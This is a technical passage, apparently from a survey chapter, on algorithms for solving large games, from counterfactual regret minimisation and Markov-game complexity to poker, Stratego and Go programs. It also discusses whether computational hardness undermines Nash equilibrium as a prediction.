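Even a linear program that is no larger than the tree can be too large to solve. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues report in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* that two-player limit Texas hold'em has almost 10¹⁸ game states, and that poker researchers typically had to reduce a game to about 10⁷ states to solve it by linear programming. Their 2007 alternative, *counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), learns a strategy through repeated play. As with multiplicative weights, average play approaches an equilibrium if each player's external regret stays low. CFR avoids listing complete plans by running a separate, simple learner at each information set.

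The learner needs to know how good each move is, even at positions that its player currently avoids. The *counterfactual value* of a move is therefore a sum over the positions in the information set. Each position contributes the expected payoff after the move, multiplied by the probability that chance and the opponent would bring the game there if the player tried to reach it. In each round, CFR does the following at every information set:

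1. Calculate the counterfactual value of each move, and the average value under the current strategy.
2. Add the difference between them to the move's running total of regret.
3. For the next round, choose moves with probabilities proportional to their positive totals. If no total is positive, choose all moves with equal probability.

The last step is called *regret matching*. After the final round, CFR returns the average strategy. At each information set, this average weights each round's strategy by the probability that the player's own moves would have led there.

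Suppose both players start Kuhn poker by choosing every move with probability 1/2, and Player 1 has the jack. If Player 1 bets, Player 2 folds or calls with equal probability, so Player 1 expects (1 − 2)/2 = −1/2. If Player 1 checks, Player 2 checks half the time and Player 1 loses 1. Otherwise Player 2 bets, and Player 1 loses 1 by folding or 2 by calling. Checking is therefore worth −5/4. These figures are the same whether Player 2 has the queen or the king. Each of these two deals has probability 1/6, so we multiply by 1/3 to get counterfactual values of −1/6 for betting and −5/12 for checking. The current strategy earns their average, −7/24, so betting has a regret of 1/8 and checking has −1/8. In the second round, Player 1 always bets with the jack.

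After the first round's updates, Player 2 always calls with the queen or king. Betting with the jack now loses 2, while checking loses only 1 because Player 1 has learned to fold the jack afterwards. The counterfactual values are −2/3 for betting and −1/3 for checking. Since Player 1 always bets with the jack in this round, checking gains a regret of 1/3 and betting gains none. The total regrets are now 1/8 for betting and 5/24 for checking, so Player 1 bets with probability 3/8 in the third round. The strategy may keep oscillating, but its average approaches an equilibrium, in which Player 1 bets with the jack at most a third of the time.

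The guarantee has two parts, and the first is that regret at each information set stays low. Regret matching chooses each move with probability proportional to its total regret when that total is positive, so multiplying each positive total by the move's new regret and adding the products gives zero. The sum of the squared positive totals can therefore rise by at most AΔ² per round, where A is the largest number of moves at any information set and Δ is the range of payoffs. After T rounds, no total exceeds Δ√(AT).

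The second part connects these local regrets to the regret of the whole strategy. The gain from switching to another complete plan equals the sum of the gains from its moves at each information set, weighted by the probability that the plan's own earlier moves lead there. These weights are at most 1, so if a player has N information sets, the average regret per round is at most

ΔN√A/√T.

In Kuhn poker Δ is 4, N is 6 and A is 2, so it takes about 11.5 million rounds to guarantee an average regret of 0.01.

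CFR does much better in practice. In their largest test, Zinkevich and colleagues used random samples of the cards to solve a simplified version of hold'em with about 1.6 × 10¹² states. Two billion rounds took less than 14 days on four processors and produced a strategy with an exploitability of only 0.0022 small bets per hand within the simplified game. Even without sampling, the general bound for that many rounds is more than a thousand times the range of payoffs, so it guarantees nothing. Zinkevich and colleagues also proved a tighter bound for poker.

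### Faster variants

The best-known variant is CFR+, which Oskari Tammelin introduced in 2014. It resets negative regret totals to zero after each round, gives later rounds more weight in the average, and updates the players one after the other. Resetting lets a move that once did badly recover faster, because it has no negative total to make up. In the example, resetting would have raised checking's total after the second round from 5/24 to 1/3, and Player 1 would have bet with the jack with probability 3/11 instead of 3/8. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), CFR's error falls in proportion to 1/√T, while CFR+'s error falls roughly as 1/T in experiments. The proven worst-case rate for CFR+ is still 1/√T.

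Other algorithms had achieved a guaranteed rate of 1/T since the early 2000s but were slower on large games. To explain this gap, Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm (2025), in *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence*, examined predictive regret matching+, which adds a forecast of the next round's payoffs to the regret totals and is often the fastest variant in practice. In one game with three actions per player, its error falls only as 1/√T because the regret totals can shrink. One round's regrets barely affect the strategy when the totals are large, but they change it abruptly when the totals are small, so the opponent can no longer forecast it.

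Zhang and colleagues' version shifts the totals so that their overall size never falls. This gives a proven rate of 1/T without any settings to tune. On benchmark games, the method was about as fast as the best alternatives. For game trees, the guarantee requires an equilibrium in which no player's own moves rule out any of that player's later decisions. Kuhn poker has such an equilibrium, since Player 1 can check with every card.

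The original proof needed two payoff evaluations per round. Sullins and Kash (2026), in *IR-PRM+ with Previous-Utility Prediction*, proved the same rate for a version that needs only one because it uses the previous round's payoffs as its forecast. Their result also holds when the players update in turn. Zhang and colleagues had also noticed that the current strategies, not just the averages, often seemed to approach equilibrium exponentially fast. Li and Huang proved this for the one-evaluation version on payoff tables if the regret totals settle at a high enough level. The fast convergence remains unexplained for game trees.

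The reason updating players in turn helps is also unclear. Li and Huang (2026) report in *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?* that it routinely makes CFR ten to a hundred times faster. The usual explanation, that seeing the opponent's new strategy works like a perfect forecast, failed their test. They gave a predictive method the same information but let it use that information only for the next choice, without adding it to the regret totals. On a family of two-by-two games, its final error was 5 to 154 times as large as that of updating in turn. Standard versions of three other explanations also failed their tests.

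No theory identifies the best variant, so researchers have also used automated search. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that repeatedly rewrites a program with a language model and keeps the best versions. They let it change how CFR accumulates regret, turns regret into a strategy, and averages strategies. They scored each candidate by its exploitability after 1,000 rounds on four small games, with lower scores being better.

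The winning program had the lowest exploitability on 15 of 18 games. Four of the 18 were training games used in the search, and the other 14 were new. Li and colleagues then removed the program's components one at a time. Three mattered most on the new games: ignoring the first 500 rounds when averaging, forgetting negative regrets quickly, and forecasting the next round. A simpler program with only these three did slightly better on the new games, which suggests that the other components had been fitted to the training games. Neither program has a convergence guarantee, and the 500-round delay may be specific to runs of 1,000 rounds.

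### Markov games

Unlike a game tree, a *Markov game* can go on forever. Lloyd Shapley introduced these games in 1953 as "stochastic games", and they are now the standard model for reinforcement learning with several agents. The game is always in one of a finite number of states, which all players can see. In each round, the current state and the players' actions determine the rewards and the probability of moving to each state. Each round's rewards count γ times as much as those of the round before, where the discount factor γ is less than 1.

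A *stationary* strategy depends only on the current state, not on the round number or earlier events. It is short to write down, and a stationary Nash equilibrium always exists. Finding one is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a payoff table, because a payoff table is a Markov game with one state.

Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* that finding a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard even for two players who take turns, with a fixed discount factor and a fixed error. By contrast, backward induction solves a finite game tree if players take turns and can see everything, and a coarse correlated equilibrium of a payoff table is easy to find even when a Nash equilibrium is not. The hardness result applies to equilibria in which players have little to gain by deviating from any state. If this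 only has to hold on average over the starting state, the result depends on the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, which OpenAI has since proved.

Correlation does not help in these games because only one player acts in each state. A stationary mediator has no simultaneous actions to coordinate and cannot link its recommendations across rounds, so its advice amounts to an independent mixed strategy for each player. Backward induction does not help either, because play can return to the same state and there is no last decision to start from.

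These loops can encode a circuit. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (Hansen and Nie, 2025) builds a NOT gate whose input is Player 2's choice and whose output is Player 1's. Player 1 can either take a fixed reward or move to a state where Player 2 chooses 0 or 1, and Player 1 earns a reward if Player 2 chooses 1. If Player 2 usually chooses 1, Player 1 moves there, which counts as choosing 0. If Player 2 usually chooses 0, Player 1 takes the fixed reward, which counts as choosing 1. Similar arrangements produce the other gates needed for a PPAD-complete circuit problem, and an equilibrium has to satisfy all the gates at once. With γ = 1/2 and rewards between 0 and 1, finding an approximate stationary equilibrium is PPAD-hard for any error below about 0.0006.

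Hansen and Nie also proved that finding an exact stationary Nash equilibrium belongs to PPAD when two players take turns, so the problem is PPAD-complete. In their proof, they search for each player's expected payoff in each state instead of the strategies. When one player is indifferent between several moves, mixing them can give the other player any expected payoff between the lowest and highest those moves give. Once the payoffs are known, a linear program finds the right mixtures.

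With three players, a single mixture has to produce the right payoffs for both opponents, so the argument fails. Hansen and Nie constructed games in which three players take turns choosing to stop or pass, and the only stationary equilibrium has irrational probabilities. They added a fourth player, who chooses between a fixed reward and a lottery over several such games. Which choice is better depends on whether a sum of square roots exceeds a given whole number, so finding an exact equilibrium with four players is at least as hard as the square-root sum problem.

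Two-player zero-sum Markov games are easier. For a fixed discount factor γ, an algorithm can estimate the value of each state, use these estimates to solve a one-round game at each state, and repeat with the resulting values. Each repetition multiplies the error by at most γ. The complexity of finding exact optimal strategies is still open, even when the players take turns.

Finding a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is hard even in games where players don't take turns. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which both players affect the rewards in every state but only one affects the transitions. Correlation can make a difference in these games, yet the problem is still PPAD-complete. It becomes easy if the player who controls the transitions has no influence on the rewards.

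Dropping the requirement of stationarity makes the problem tractable. Discounting makes distant rewards negligible, so an algorithm can cut the game off after a limited number of rounds. For γ = 0.9 and an error of 1% of the payoff range, about 46 rounds are enough. The algorithm works backwards from the last round. In each state it adds the discounted value of what follows to the current rewards, then uses a linear program to find a coarse correlated equilibrium of the resulting payoff table. The recommendations depend on the round number as well as the state, so the loops are no longer an obstacle. If players take turns, the algorithm only has to pick one player's best move at a time, and the result is even an approximate Nash equilibrium. These turn-taking games are therefore hard because players are required to behave the same way every time they return to a state.

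Players can also learn such an equilibrium without knowing the rewards or transition probabilities in advance. Earlier methods either needed a number of trials that grew exponentially with the number of players or, like V-learning, produced strategies that depended on the whole history of play. Daskalakis and colleagues gave an algorithm whose strategies depend only on the state and the round number. It takes polynomial time and a polynomial number of trials, and players can run it independently if they share a source of random numbers. For games where one player controls the transitions, Farina and colleagues point out that ordinary no-regret learning finds a coarse correlated equilibrium efficiently if a shared random draw at the start can influence the players' behaviour in every later state.

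## What AI systems compute in very large games

Counterfactual regret minimisation keeps a running total for every move at every information set. Games such as Stratego have far too many information sets for that, so strong programs have to compute something less than an equilibrium of the whole game. These programs differ in the solution concept they aim at, the guarantee that comes with the result, and how people have tested it.

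### A solved poker game

Two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which bets have fixed sizes, is the smallest form of poker that people play competitively. It has about 3 × 10¹⁴ information sets, or 1.4 × 10¹³ if we merge those that differ only by a symmetry such as swapping two suits. In 1997, Koller and Pfeffer thought it unlikely that anyone would ever solve full-scale poker. Bowling, Burch and colleagues announced in 2015 that they had solved this version with CFR+, and they explain how in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2017).

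The regrets and strategies would have filled 262 terabytes. Compression cut this to about 11, spread over the disks of 200 computers. After 1,579 rounds and 68.5 days, their program, Cepheus, had an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand. (The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand.)

Bowling and colleagues illustrate how small Cepheus's weakness is by imagining someone who plays the perfect counter-strategy against it for 70 years, 12 hours a day, at 200 hands an hour, or about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the average over the lifetime has a standard deviation of 5/√61,000,000, or 0.64 thousandths of a big blind. An advantage has to exceed 1.64 standard deviations, or 1.05 thousandths of a big blind per hand, to stand out from luck at the usual 95% level, and the advantage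 over Cepheus is smaller than that.

They could make this claim because they had calculated an exact best response to Cepheus. The same calculation for earlier programs shows how little we can learn from a match. The figures below are in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| Program | Loss to a best response | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2008 | 267 | 22.5 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 18.9 |
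| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 10.8 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8.0 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9.2 |
| Cepheus 2014 | 1 | 0 |

The 2009 program did better against Cepheus than its predecessor had, but it was far more exploitable. A player who folded every hand would lose 750, and a perfect opponent could have won more than half that amount from the 2009 program. This weakness was not apparent from its matches, in which it lost by small margins even to near-perfect play.

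### Abstraction and re-solving

In no-limit hold'em, players choose how much to bet, and the two-player game has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points. The standard approach, *abstraction*, is to group similar hands together, allow only a few bet sizes, and solve the smaller game that results. The solution, called the *blueprint*, then guides play in the full game. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) describes a key part of their program Libratus, which improved its blueprint during play by solving the part of the game it had reached in finer detail.

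A chess program can analyze the current position on its own, because the best move depends on nothing else. Hidden information makes this harder, as in a game where Player 1 sees the result of a coin toss and Player 2 does not. Player 1 can either sell the coin, gaining 0.50 if it landed heads and losing 0.50 if it landed tails, or play on. If Player 1 plays on, Player 2 guesses the result, and Player 1 loses 1 if the guess is right and wins 1 if it is wrong.

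Player 2 should guess heads a quarter of the time. Player 1 then earns the same from playing on as from selling, 0.50 on heads and −0.50 on tails, for an average of 0. If the two sale prices were swapped, Player 2 should guess heads three-quarters of the time, even though the guessing stage itself would be unchanged.

Suppose that in the blueprint Player 1 plays on with three-quarters of heads and half of tails. The obvious way to re-solve the guessing stage is to take these frequencies as given. Three-fifths of the coins that reach that stage are then heads, so Player 2 always guesses heads. But Player 1 can then earn 0.75 on average by selling every heads and playing on with every tails.

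*Safe* re-solving prevents this by adding an option to the calculation. Player 1 can skip the guessing stage and take what a best response to Player 2's blueprint would have earned there. Suppose this is 0 on heads and 0.50 on tails. Player 2's new strategy must hold Player 1 to these amounts, so it cannot be more exploitable than the blueprint. An earlier safe method chooses Player 2's strategy to keep Player 1 as far below both limits as possible. Player 2 then guesses heads five-eighths of the time, which holds Player 1 to −0.25 on heads and 0.25 on tails. But Player 1 can still sell on heads and average 0.375.

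Brown and Sandholm improved on this by counting what Player 1 gives up to reach the subgame. On heads, Player 1 gives up a sale worth 0.50 by playing on, so Player 2 can let Player 1 earn up to 0.50 there and concentrate on tails. Player 2 then goes back to guessing heads a quarter of the time, and Player 1's average falls to 0. A program that might re-solve several subgames has to divide this allowance among them, or it would count the same sacrifice more than once.

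Libratus repeatedly re-solved subgames during a hand. When an opponent bet an amount that was missing from the abstraction, it solved a new subgame that included that bet. Earlier programs had rounded such bets to the nearest size in the abstraction. In January 2017, Libratus beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand. Its designers aimed at a Nash equilibrium, but the safety guarantee ensures only that the new strategy is no more exploitable than the blueprint, and nobody knew how exploitable the blueprint was in the full game.

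### Adding best responses

Abstraction requires a designer to decide in advance which hands and bets are alike. Population methods instead find the strategies that matter by repeatedly computing best responses. The basic version is *double oracle*, which Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum introduced in 2003. It starts with a small table containing a few actions for each player, solves it, finds each player's best response to that solution in the full game, adds these responses to the table, and repeats. Some of the security-game algorithms mentioned earlier work this way.

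Suppose the table for rock-paper-scissors contains only rock. The best response is paper, so the method adds it. With rock and paper in the table, both players choose paper, and the best response is scissors. With all three, each player mixes equally and no action does better, so the method stops. It had to add every action in this game, but in a larger one it may stop with most actions still missing. The solution is still an equilibrium of the full game, because neither player can do better with any action, including the missing ones.

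When an action is a complete plan for a game like StarCraft, finding a best response takes a long run of reinforcement learning. In 2017, Marc Lanctot and colleagues proposed using reinforcement learning for this step in a method called *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO). DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level in StarCraft II in 2019, trained in a league that included "exploiters", programs whose only task was to beat the others. In games this large, failing to find a better response is no longer a reliable reason to stop, because one may still exist.

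Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, describe all these methods as an outer loop that picks opponents around an inner loop that learns to beat them. They ask whether the outer loop is necessary. They report that Max Rudolph and colleagues found a well-tuned *policy gradient* method did at least as well as PSRO, counterfactual regret minimisation and neural versions of fictitious play on standard benchmark games. A policy gradient method shifts probability towards moves that turned out better than expected.

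### Putting a brake on self-play

The simplest choice of opponent is the program's current self. The trouble with it appeared in the earlier example with f(x, y) = xy, where both sides moved away from the equilibrium at (0, 0). *Regularisation*, a penalty for straying from a reference strategy, works as a brake. Suppose each side also pays τ/2 times the square of its own number. With a step size of η, x becomes (1 − ητ)x − ηy and y becomes (1 − ητ)y + ηx, so each step multiplies the squared distance from (0, 0) by

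(1 − ητ)² + η².

For η = 0.1 and τ = 0.1 this is 0.990, and the two sides spiral inwards. With a weaker penalty of τ = 0.01 and the same step size, it is 1.008, and they spiral outwards again. They converge only if η is less than 2τ/(1 + τ²), so a weaker penalty requires smaller steps.

In this example the reference point is also the equilibrium. Usually the two differ, and the penalty then pulls both sides away from the equilibrium. DeepNash, DeepMind's program for the board game Stratego, dealt with this by learning under a penalty until play settled, making the result the new reference, and repeating the process. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presents Ataraxos, a program that reduces the penalty and the step size together during training. Both methods have convergence proofs for small or idealised two-player zero-sum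 games, but the proofs do not extend to large neural networks that learn from samples of play.

### Stratego

Each Stratego player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until it attacks or is attacked. The best poker programs reason about every hand the opponent might hold, which is feasible because Texas hold'em has only 1,326 possible hands. A Stratego opponent's pieces can be in more than 10³³ arrangements, too many to consider one by one.

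DeepNash therefore played directly from its network, without search. In *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information*, Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022) wrote that its style of play converges to a Nash equilibrium, which makes it very hard to exploit. As evidence, they reported that it won 84% of its games against expert players on the website Gravon, placing it in the site's all-time top three.

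That evidence was weaker than it looked. By 2022, according to Sokota and colleagues, most strong players had left Gravon. DeepNash's opponents did not know that they were playing a program or that its strategy was fixed, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who tried it beat it. Sokota and colleagues have a rival program to promote, but they asked for a direct match, and DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

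Ataraxos learns by self-play with one network that arranges the pieces and another that moves them. For the moving network, the reference strategy is to pick a movable piece at random and then a random legal move for it. When the penalty shrank too slowly, the program never reached its full strength, and when it shrank too fast, the program improved quickly at first but then became predictable, stopped learning, and was often easy to exploit.

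A third network learns from the finished program's games to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. With its help, Ataraxos can search:

1. Sample possible arrangements of the hidden pieces.
2. For each candidate move, play the game on from these arrangements for up to 40 moves, with the moving network choosing for both sides, and average the estimated results.
3. Use the averages to make one more regularised update, as in training, but only to the current decision. Draw the move from the updated probabilities.

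The search takes a little over a second per move on one graphics processor. In tests against other versions, it raised the program's Elo rating from 2095 to 2218. (A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of games.) The penalty for departing from the moving network's probabilities matters here too. When Sokota and colleagues removed it, the rating fell to 1733, far below that of the network with no search, because the search exploited quirks of its simulated opponent that real opponents did not share. Replacing the learned guesses about hidden pieces with much cruder ones lowered the rating only to 2148.

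Training cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash, and took about 160 million games instead of 5.5 billion.

Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion whom many regard as the best player ever, then played 20 games against Ataraxos over three weeks. Ataraxos won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. The match tested exploitability better than the Gravon games did, because Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt, had time between games to look for a repeatable trick, and earned a bonus for every win or draw. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games at the 2025 world championship.

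The same design beat the best earlier programs at Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and at *dou dizhu*, in which one player faces a team of two. Two-player zero-sum theory doesn't cover either game, so the only support for using the method in them is its performance.

### Generals.io

The agent that Straka and colleagues built for Generals.io has even fewer parts. In this online strategy game, two armies expand across a grid, each seeing only the squares next to its own territory, until one captures the other's base. Many programs for such games first imitate human experts, earn small rewards for progress, or train against a pool of past opponents. This agent skips imitation, plays only against its current self, and learns only from wins and losses. It also has no belief network. The only restraint on its learning is a bonus for keeping its choices random.

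Training starts with the bases a few squares apart and gradually separates them, because an untrained agent moves at random and almost never finds a distant enemy base. The agent also learns only from the quarter of its moves whose results differed most from its predictions, which roughly doubles the number of training rounds that fit into a day. Finally, the version that plays in public uses a running average of the network's parameters over about the last thousand rounds. After the early stages of training, this average was 65 Elo points stronger than the latest version. The method resembles the averaging in regret minimisation, but averaging a network's parameters is not the same as averaging its strategies, and Straka and colleagues do not settle why it helps.

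In smaller experiments, agents trained without intermediate rewards played worse than agents that received them. The gap was 150 Elo points after one day of training and 90 after two. Straka and colleagues expect it to keep closing with more training, but they did not run the comparison long enough to see whether it disappears.

After a week of training on four graphics processors, the agent played on the game's public ladder for two months. It came first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of 1,147 rated games. Its record against the two strongest human players was 189–67 and 32–18, but none of these results measures how far its strategy is from an equilibrium.

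### Continuous actions

If an action is a position on a map or a way of dividing a budget, the possible actions cannot be listed and each given a probability. A neural network can generate actions instead, but simple networks tend to produce actions from only one region when the equilibrium covers several. *Diffusion models*, which many image generators use, start from random noise and refine it step by step, and they can represent distributions with many separate clusters.

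A method closely related to multiplicative weights updates a strategy by multiplying the probability of each action by e^(u/η), where u is the action's expected payoff against the opponent's current strategy and η controls the size of the change. This is hard to do with a diffusion model, which normally learns from samples of the distribution it should imitate, because nobody has samples of the updated strategy. Wang, Satish and colleagues (2026), in *DiffNash*, instead draw samples from the current model and weight each one by e^(u/η) when they retrain it. They prove that a model that perfectly fits these weighted samples represents the updated strategy. To save time, they also reuse old samples, correcting for how far the strategy has moved since.

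They tested the method on a game in which guards protect a forest from illegal loggers, and on Colonel Blotto, in which two players divide their forces among several battlefields. They measured the sum of the two players' exploitabilities. In the forest game it was 35.6% lower on average than with the best alternative, though the improvement ranged from about 7% to more than 60%. In Blotto the average improvement was 24.7%, but an earlier diffusion method did slightly better in half the settings.

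These figures are estimates because Wang and colleagues could not calculate exact best responses. They instead used an evolutionary search that keeps the promising actions and varies them at random.

### Looking for weaknesses

For every game in this section after limit hold'em, a program's exploitability can't be measured exactly, because that requires a best response and the game tree is too large to search for one. Testers can only build an attacker and play it against the program. If the attacker wins more than the value of the game, the difference is a lower bound on the program's exploitability. A failed attack doesn't show that the program is unexploitable, since a better attacker might succeed.

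Even a crude attacker can find large weaknesses in a program's strategy. In 2017 Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling published one for no-limit hold'em that looks only at its current decision and assumes that nobody will bet again afterwards. Several leading programs built on abstraction had been doing well in competitions against each other, but they lost to this attacker by more than three big blinds per hand, over four times what they would have lost by folding every hand.

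Go has no hidden information and no chance, so a perfect strategy exists, and programs that combine self-play with search have been far stronger than any human for years. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker against a frozen copy of one such program, KataGo, and reported in 2023 that it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The attacker is not a strong Go player. It wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which KataGo evaluates as safe until it is too late to save. A strong amateur learned the method and beat KataGo without help from a computer during the games.

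In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training KataGo on positions from the attack, repeatedly training it against new attackers, and replacing its network with one of a different design. Some of these stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three, and most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same ring. Patching known weaknesses therefore did not make the program robust, even though Go has no hidden information.

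KataGo's record against people did not reveal this weakness. Niemeijer tested Ataraxos harder than Gravon's players had tested DeepNash, but a person can play only dozens of games against a program, while a trained attacker can play millions. Match results against people therefore cannot rule out a similar weakness in Ataraxos or the Generals.io agent.

### More than two players

With more than two players, even a perfect equilibrium strategy would not be safe, as the example of the debtor and the two creditors showed. Brown and Sandholm's 2019 program Pluribus still played six-player no-limit hold'em, using methods much like those of Libratus. Six copies of the program learned a blueprint by counterfactual regret minimisation in eight days on a single server. During play, Pluribus searched only a few moves ahead. Beyond that point, it let each player choose between the blueprint and three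 variations, one favouring folding, one calling and one raising, so that its strategy would not depend on a single guess about how the hand would continue.

Low regret guarantees only that the copies' joint history of play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. This guarantee does not cover Pluribus's matches, where it played one copy's strategy against opponents it had not trained with, so the evidence for its strength is experimental. Over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, it won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand after a correction for luck, with a standard error of 25 thousandths. Poker may be a favourable case for this method, because the rules forbid players to cooperate and most hands soon come down to two players.

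Self-play alone works less well in the full game of Diplomacy. Seven players, each controlling a European power, negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time, and they need allies to do well. Researchers at Meta found that a program trained purely by self-play was superhuman in a two-player version, but that in the full game a single copy did poorly among players with human habits. The copies had converged on their own conventions, much as two firms might both adopt standard A, and these didn't help a copy whose neighbours followed different conventions.

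Meta's Cicero (2022) started from a model of how people play. It predicted that a player would choose an action with probability proportional to h·e^(u/λ), where h is the probability that a model trained on human games assigns to the action and u is the action's expected payoff. The prediction stays close to human play when λ is large and approaches a best response when λ is small. This is regularisation again, with human play as the reference, but here the designers wanted to keep the pull towards the reference. Cicero chose its own moves in a similar way, and a language model wrote messages to match its plans.

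In 40 anonymous online games against 82 people, Cicero scored more than twice the average and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than once. Cicero was not designed to be unexploitable, and its success depended on predicting these particular opponents. It would have needed different data for a community with different habits.

### Language models as players

General-purpose language models also pick up human conventions from text, without anyone training them towards a particular solution concept. In 2025 Elif Akata, Eric Schulz and colleagues published tests of several models in repeated two-by-two games. GPT-4 did well in games that reward self-interest. It did badly in a game with the same structure as the standards game, where it kept choosing its own favourite option even when its partner alternated between the two. When the researchers asked it to predict its partner's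 move before choosing, it began to alternate as well. It seems to have failed at first because it didn't use a prediction it was able to make.

Richard Zhuang and colleagues built PokerBench (2025), a set of 11,000 poker decisions with answers from equilibrium-solving software. GPT-4, the best of the models they had not specially trained, agreed with the software on a little over half of them. This score is hard to translate into exploitability because an equilibrium strategy often mixes several moves. A player who chooses a different move from the software may lose nothing by it, but can lose a great deal through one rare but predictable mistake.

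Bargaining often has no single right answer, because many ways of dividing the gains can be equilibria. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues therefore compared agents' results directly. In a 2025 competition, people wrote instructions for negotiating agents, which then conducted more than 180,000 negotiations with each other. Warm agents did better overall, while dominant agents were good at claiming a larger share of what was available. Both findings match research on human negotiators.

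Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so its scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Stronger models should make fewer plain mistakes in poker, but it is less clear that they would avoid mismatches like the one between the two firms' programs.

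## Does hardness count against equilibrium as a model of strategic agents?

None of the programs in the last section had to find an exact Nash equilibrium to play well. Economists, however, often use Nash equilibrium to predict what people and firms will do, and such a prediction can come true only if the players reach the equilibrium. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (Babichenko and Rubinstein, 2016) quotes a famous remark by the computer scientist Kamal Jain: "If your laptop can't find it, then neither can the market." *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, by Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, similarly calls it "ludicrous" to expect real agents to find an equilibrium that would take the fastest computers lifetimes of the universe to find.

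The argument has four premises:

1. An equilibrium is a credible prediction only if the players can reach it.
2. A computer can efficiently simulate the players and their interaction.
3. No efficient method finds a Nash equilibrium in every game.
4. The games that are hard to solve resemble the games that matter.

If players always reached an equilibrium quickly, simulating them would be an efficient way to find one. So if the premises are true, players in some games that matter will not reach an equilibrium in any reasonable time.

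### Forecasts, advice and stability

Besides forecasting, Nash equilibrium can be used to test whether a piece of advice or an agreement is stable. Suppose an industry body recommends that both firms in the standards game adopt A. Each firm can check that it would lose by switching alone. The same check takes polynomial time for any payoff table, even if finding the recommendation took years, so PPAD-hardness does not affect the test.

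There is also an old argument that a successful theory of a game must predict a Nash equilibrium. If it predicted anything else and the players believed it, at least one of them would gain by doing something different. This limits which predictions could remain correct once the players knew them, but it does not show that anyone can find such a prediction.

In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) similarly distinguish being in equilibrium from converging to one, which is more demanding. Rational players who know their own payoffs and each other's strategies must already be in equilibrium, but players with the same information who start out of equilibrium may never reach one.

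Roughgarden points out that in many uses of equilibrium, someone has to find it, whether a player or the designer of a market. Requiring that players can reach an equilibrium is reasonable when an economist is forecasting how a new market will behave, but not when the question is whether an existing arrangement will last.

### Simulating a market

Roughgarden knows of no evidence that people are better at finding equilibria than any efficient program, and he argues against the idea. First, he sees no reason why a computer could not, in principle, approximate how one person reaches a decision. Second, a group's behaviour is a sequence of such decisions and the interactions between them, so if a program can simulate each member in polynomial time, it can also simulate a polynomial number of them interacting for a polynomial number of steps.

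A market has a lot of computing power because its members all think at once, but some games can require far more. In the games of Savani and von Stengel with 100 actions per player, the shortest Lemke–Howson path takes about 10¹⁶ steps. If a billion traders could divide those steps perfectly and each did one per second, they would finish in about four months. With 200 actions, they would need roughly 10¹⁵ years.

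A more serious objection is that people rarely start with only a payoff table. Drivers keep to one side of the road because everyone else already does, and a simulation given only the payoffs would lack this information. Shared history or published advice can lead players to an equilibrium they could not have found themselves. The advice can be short, because by the sampling theorem about (log N)² bits are enough to describe an approximate equilibrium of a two-player game with N actions each, if the permitted error is fixed.

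But if the advice came from earlier trial and error, a computer could simulate that process too, so the process cannot have been both fast and successful in every game. Conventions help explain how people reach equilibrium in familiar games, but they help less with new ones, such as an auction whose rules nobody has used before.

### Learning with private payoffs

The claim that no efficient method exists depends on the unproved conjecture that PPAD contains hard problems. Some results about learning do not need this conjecture, because they restrict what the players know instead of how fast they can compute.

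Hart and Mas-Colell call a learning rule *uncoupled* if each player's adjustments may depend on its own payoffs and on everyone's strategies, but not on the other players' payoffs. Fictitious play and multiplicative weights are both uncoupled. The theorem is about rules that adjust mixed strategies smoothly and deterministically, based only on the current strategies. It shows that no uncoupled rule of this kind can guarantee convergence to a Nash equilibrium, even in games with only one. (Convergence here has to be exponentially fast once play is close to the equilibrium.)

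One proof uses a game with three players and two actions each. Player 1 wants to choose a different action from Player 2, Player 2 from Player 3, and Player 3 from Player 1. In the only equilibrium, everyone plays each action with probability 1/2.

Suppose Player 1 moves to a probability of 0.51 while the others stay at 1/2. These probabilities would be the equilibrium of a slightly different game, in which Player 3 earns about 1.04 instead of 1 for one of the two ways of mismatching Player 1. In that game, a successful rule must leave every player's probability unchanged. Player 1's payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule must leave Player 1 at 0.51 in the original game too.

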